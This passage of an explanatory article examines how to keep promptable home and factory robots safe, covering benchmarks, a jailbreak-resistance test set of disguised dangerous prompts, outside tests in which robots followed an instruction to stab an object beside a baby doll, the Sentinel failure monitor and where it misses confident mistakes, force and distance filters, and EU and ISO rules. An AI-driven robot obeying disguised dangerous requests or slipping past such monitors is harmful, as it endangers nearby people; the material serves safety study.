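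An owner who knows about a danger can simply state it. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, points out that a goal such as "the mug is on the shelf" doesn't express everything the robot must avoid on the way. His system LIMP translates verbal instructions into explicit constraints and lets people inspect the translation. In temporal logic, a language for such constraints, a rule against carrying drinks over the laptop could be

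G ¬(carrying a drink ∧ above the laptop)

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A planner can check a whole plan against this rule before the robot moves. The check is only as good as the robot's description of the scene, however. If the software has labelled the bleach as water, a plan to pour it into the mug will comply with a rule against pouring bleach.

### Rules and common sense in the model

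A model may have learned in pretraining that bleach is poisonous, even if no demonstration involved bleach. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of knowledge. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% for alignment on the first version, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Alignment is the benchmark's measure of how well a model judges whether something is safe and desirable.

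For the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote scenes based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. They also gave models a list of a robot's physical limits and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the leading models at the time.

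| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a described scene | 92.3% correct (average of the three leading models) |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct (average of the three) |
| Judge whether a proposed action would raise or lower the risk | 74% correct (best model) |
| Judge how severe the injury could be after the action | 66% correct (best model) |
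| Point only to objects that respect the robot's limits | 38.6–75% of answers broke a limit, depending on the model |

These models are more than a year old and their successors probably do better, so the gap between the rows matters more than the exact scores. Models were much less reliable at judging how an action would affect a danger than at naming the danger in a written scene. They also often broke the robot's physical limits when they had to apply them to a picture, and the leading models' errors were most common with limits that depended on the type and shape of the gripper. Most models recognised risks less well in video than in text. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot, generally did worse than large ones.

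No robot moved in any of these tests. A model might answer correctly that a box is too heavy while the policy it supervises still lifts it. ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind (2026), comes closer to testing action. It measures whether a planner refuses to send a dangerous command to the policy, recognises an impossible task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

In November 2026, the company added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the language model supervising the new Gemini Robotics 2.5 resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Either set of figures would be a large improvement,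 but all of them come from the company, and Infobae notes that no one outside it has verified the results.

Resistance to disguised requests would not necessarily help with the bleach, because the owner's request is straightforward and the danger is a bottle she may not know is there. DeepMind's other new figures are more relevant to her situation. The company says that Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks safely 33% more often with obstacles nearby and 43% more often with people nearby. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 33% increase could mean going from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%.

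Tests by an outside group, Robocurve, suggest that robots do carry out dangerous instructions. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, citing the British newspaper Metro, reports that the robots exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27% of tests. In one test, a baby doll lay next to a baguette, and the instruction was to stab the object that wasn't the bread. When Robocurve blurred the camera images, the share of unsafe tests rose to 88%. This suggests that a robot's ability to avoid harm depends heavily on clear images. For example, the information that bleach is poisonous helps only if the model recognises the bottle. The report doesn't name the models, so the results can't be compared with DeepMind's.

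Developers also use models to detect people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's planner stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and let it resume only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory that needs a guaranteed stop has to install another system.

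### Monitors that watch the robot work

A failure detector is a program that watches an attempt and raises an alarm if it seems to be going wrong. Agia developed one called Sentinel, which looks for erratic movements and a lack of progress.

To find erratic movements, Sentinel uses the fact that many policies plan in overlapping blocks. Suppose a policy predicts its next 16 movements, carries out eight and then predicts another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same stretch of time, so they should be similar. If the old plan had the gripper passing to the left of the mug and the new one has it passing to the right, the policy may be confused. Sentinel measures the difference between the two sets of predictions and adds up the differences over the attempt:

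S = Σ D(old plan, new plan)

D is a statistical distance that is small when the two plans agree. If the total S passes a threshold, Sentinel raises an alarm. Developers can set the threshold using only successful attempts, so they don't have to collect examples of every way the robot might fail. They can, for instance, choose a threshold that only 5% of successful attempts exceed.

A robot can also get stuck while moving consistently, for example by pushing a drawer that is already closed. Sentinel therefore has a second part, which uses a vision-language model to check from images of the attempt whether the task is progressing.

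A failure detector's alarms are less useful when the robot rarely fails. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts, and the robot fails in 1% of its jobs. In 1,000 jobs, the detector will raise about nine correct alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. An owner who keeps finding false alarms may start to ignore the real ones too.

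One-shot learning makes the threshold harder to set because a task the owner has just invented has no successful attempts to measure. A threshold from older tasks might be too strict if the new task naturally involves more changes of plan, or too lenient if it involves fewer, and in either case the 5% would no longer hold. Asking the owner to watch the first few attempts would provide some data, but while watching she could just stop the robot herself.

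A robot can do the wrong thing without hesitating. If it picks up the bottle of bleach and pours it into the mug, each plan will be consistent with the one before and the mug will fill as expected. Both parts of Sentinel could miss the mistake, unless the vision-language model happened to read the label. A detector that looks for hesitation is also poorly suited to catching a policy that takes its task from the background of the scene, as π0 did.

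Even a correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough and the robot has a safe way to stop. Freezing is usually fine for an arm holding an empty mug, but it could make things worse if the arm is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's hand or if the robot balances on two legs.

### Limits on movement and force

Other protections don't depend on whether the robot has understood the task. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors, and changes a command only if it would break a fixed limit. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 30 cm from a person. If d is the current distance in metres, the engineer defines

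h = d − 0.3

so that h is positive while the robot respects the limit. The filter then replaces the policy's command u_policy with the closest command u that satisfies an inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the gripper may use up the remaining distance. With α = 2 per second and a person who stands still, the gripper may approach at up to 0.4 m/s from 50 cm away, at 0.1 m/s from 35 cm, and not at all from 30 cm. If the policy asks for less than that, the filter does nothing. If the inequality always holds, the gripper can slow down towards the limit but never cross it.

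If someone 50 cm away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gripper has to retreat at 0.6 m/s to satisfy the same inequality. If the arm can't move that fast, or has a wall behind it, the guarantee no longer holds. The filter also needs accurate measurements, so engineers add a margin for error. In a test with a rope, Qiu and colleagues assumed that their tracked points could be off by 5 mm and that their model of the rope was slightly wrong, so they widened the clearance from 38.0 cm to 39.3 cm. They chose some of the values behind this margin for illustration, and in practice someone would have to measure them.

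The filter should run on the robot, because a remote model reacts too slowly. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and UA.News reports that this delays its responses to commands. If a stop command takes half a second to arrive, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 50 cm. Parada describes a layered design for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, in which the model reasons about safety before it acts and triggers on-board systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. This is sensible as long as the most important limits are always active, because the model won't trigger a safety system if it hasn't detected the danger.

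Limits on force and speed reduce the harm from many mistakes that nobody foresaw. A weak, slow arm that misjudges where a person is will probably bump into them without injuring them. The harm also depends on what the arm is holding. A force of 20 newtons applied through a padded surface of 10 cm² produces a pressure of 2 newtons per square centimetre, while the same force through one square millimetre of a knife's edge produces a pressure a thousand times higher. A force limit that is adequate for an empty gripper may therefore be far too high for one holding a knife.

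A filter that receives only positions, speeds and forces cannot distinguish bleach from water, because these are practically the same for both liquids. Engineers could add a term for what is in the bottle, but the filter would then depend on the same recognition software as the rest of the system.

This dependence matters when estimating how well the protections work together. Suppose the model's common sense, the failure detector and the filter each miss one dangerous bottle in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one bottle in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three rely on one camera that misreads one label in ten, they will miss the same bottles, and the combined failure rate stays at one in ten. A second protection helps most when it doesn't rely on the same information, as with a lid that the robot physically can't open.

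### What the standards and the law require

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and its application in Part 2. The application includes the gripper, the objects it handles, the surroundings and the task. An arm that stacks cardboard boxes safely may be dangerous when it handles sheet metal, so whoever sets up the application has to assess the risks of that use, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard excludes consumer products, so it doesn't cover a robot in its owner's kitchen.

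The standard and related guidance on force limits inspired Jindal and colleagues' benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. A high score is not evidence that a robot complies with the standard, because compliance depends on the complete application, not on a model's answers to questions.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive and, as corrected in July 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It sets several requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase aimed at machine learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

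The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs a safety function. If a self-evolving model keeps the arm away from people, an independent body must assess that system before the manufacturer can sell it. A manufacturer can avoid this assessment by using a conventional scanner and a fixed program to stop the arm, and letting the learned policy decide only what to do within the limits they set. This is also good engineering, because engineers can test a fixed program far more thoroughly than a policy that responds to any demonstration.

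It is less clear whether these terms cover a prompted robot. Fine-tuning on the owner's recordings changes the weights, so the machine's behaviour can reasonably be said to evolve. That is harder to argue for in-context learning, which leaves the weights fixed, although the behaviour it produces is just as new to someone standing next to the arm. The regulation also excludes some household appliances that fall under other EU laws, so the rules for a kitchen robot may depend on how its maker classifies it.

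### When the user adds a task after the assessment

Both sets of rules depend on someone being able to say in advance what the machine is for. This is still possible with a learned policy if the job is fixed. Apptronik, a maker of humanoid robots, and Mercedes-Benz had the Apollo 2 robot take metal brackets from boxes and arrange them on trays in two car factories. Google DeepMind reports a 96% success rate. An assessor can examine that job, including the weight and edges of the brackets and the places where people walk.

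Suppose a worker at the same factory then records a 12-second demonstration of the robot decanting solvent. The assessment did not cover splashes, fumes or fire. The robot and its weights are the same, and the worker may not think of the recording as a change to the machine. The employer can forbid new tasks until a safety engineer has approved them, but approval takes far longer than the demonstration and removes much of the advantage of teaching a robot in seconds.

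Under the EU regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after its sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. A digital change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain additional protective measures. The maker of a promptable robot plainly foresees that customers will teach it tasks, so a demonstration would probably not count, and the maker would remain responsible for a machine whose tasks it doesn't know.

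So far, makers have mainly restricted who gets the robots and added layers of protection. DeepMind has given Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to partner companies, and it warns potential testers that it hasn't tried its models on every make of robot. These precautions are reasonable for a trial, but they don't establish what a maker should assess before selling a robot to the public.

A maker could assess a range of conditions instead of a list of tasks. It might allow any task with cool, blunt objects under one kilogram, at low speed, within a marked area, and exclude knives, heat and chemicals. The limits on speed, area and weight are easy to enforce because the robot can measure them directly. The ban on chemicals is harder to enforce because the robot would have to distinguish a bottle of bleach from a similar-looking bottle of water. Until it can do that reliably, the maker would have to tell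 the owner to keep cleaning products out of its reach.
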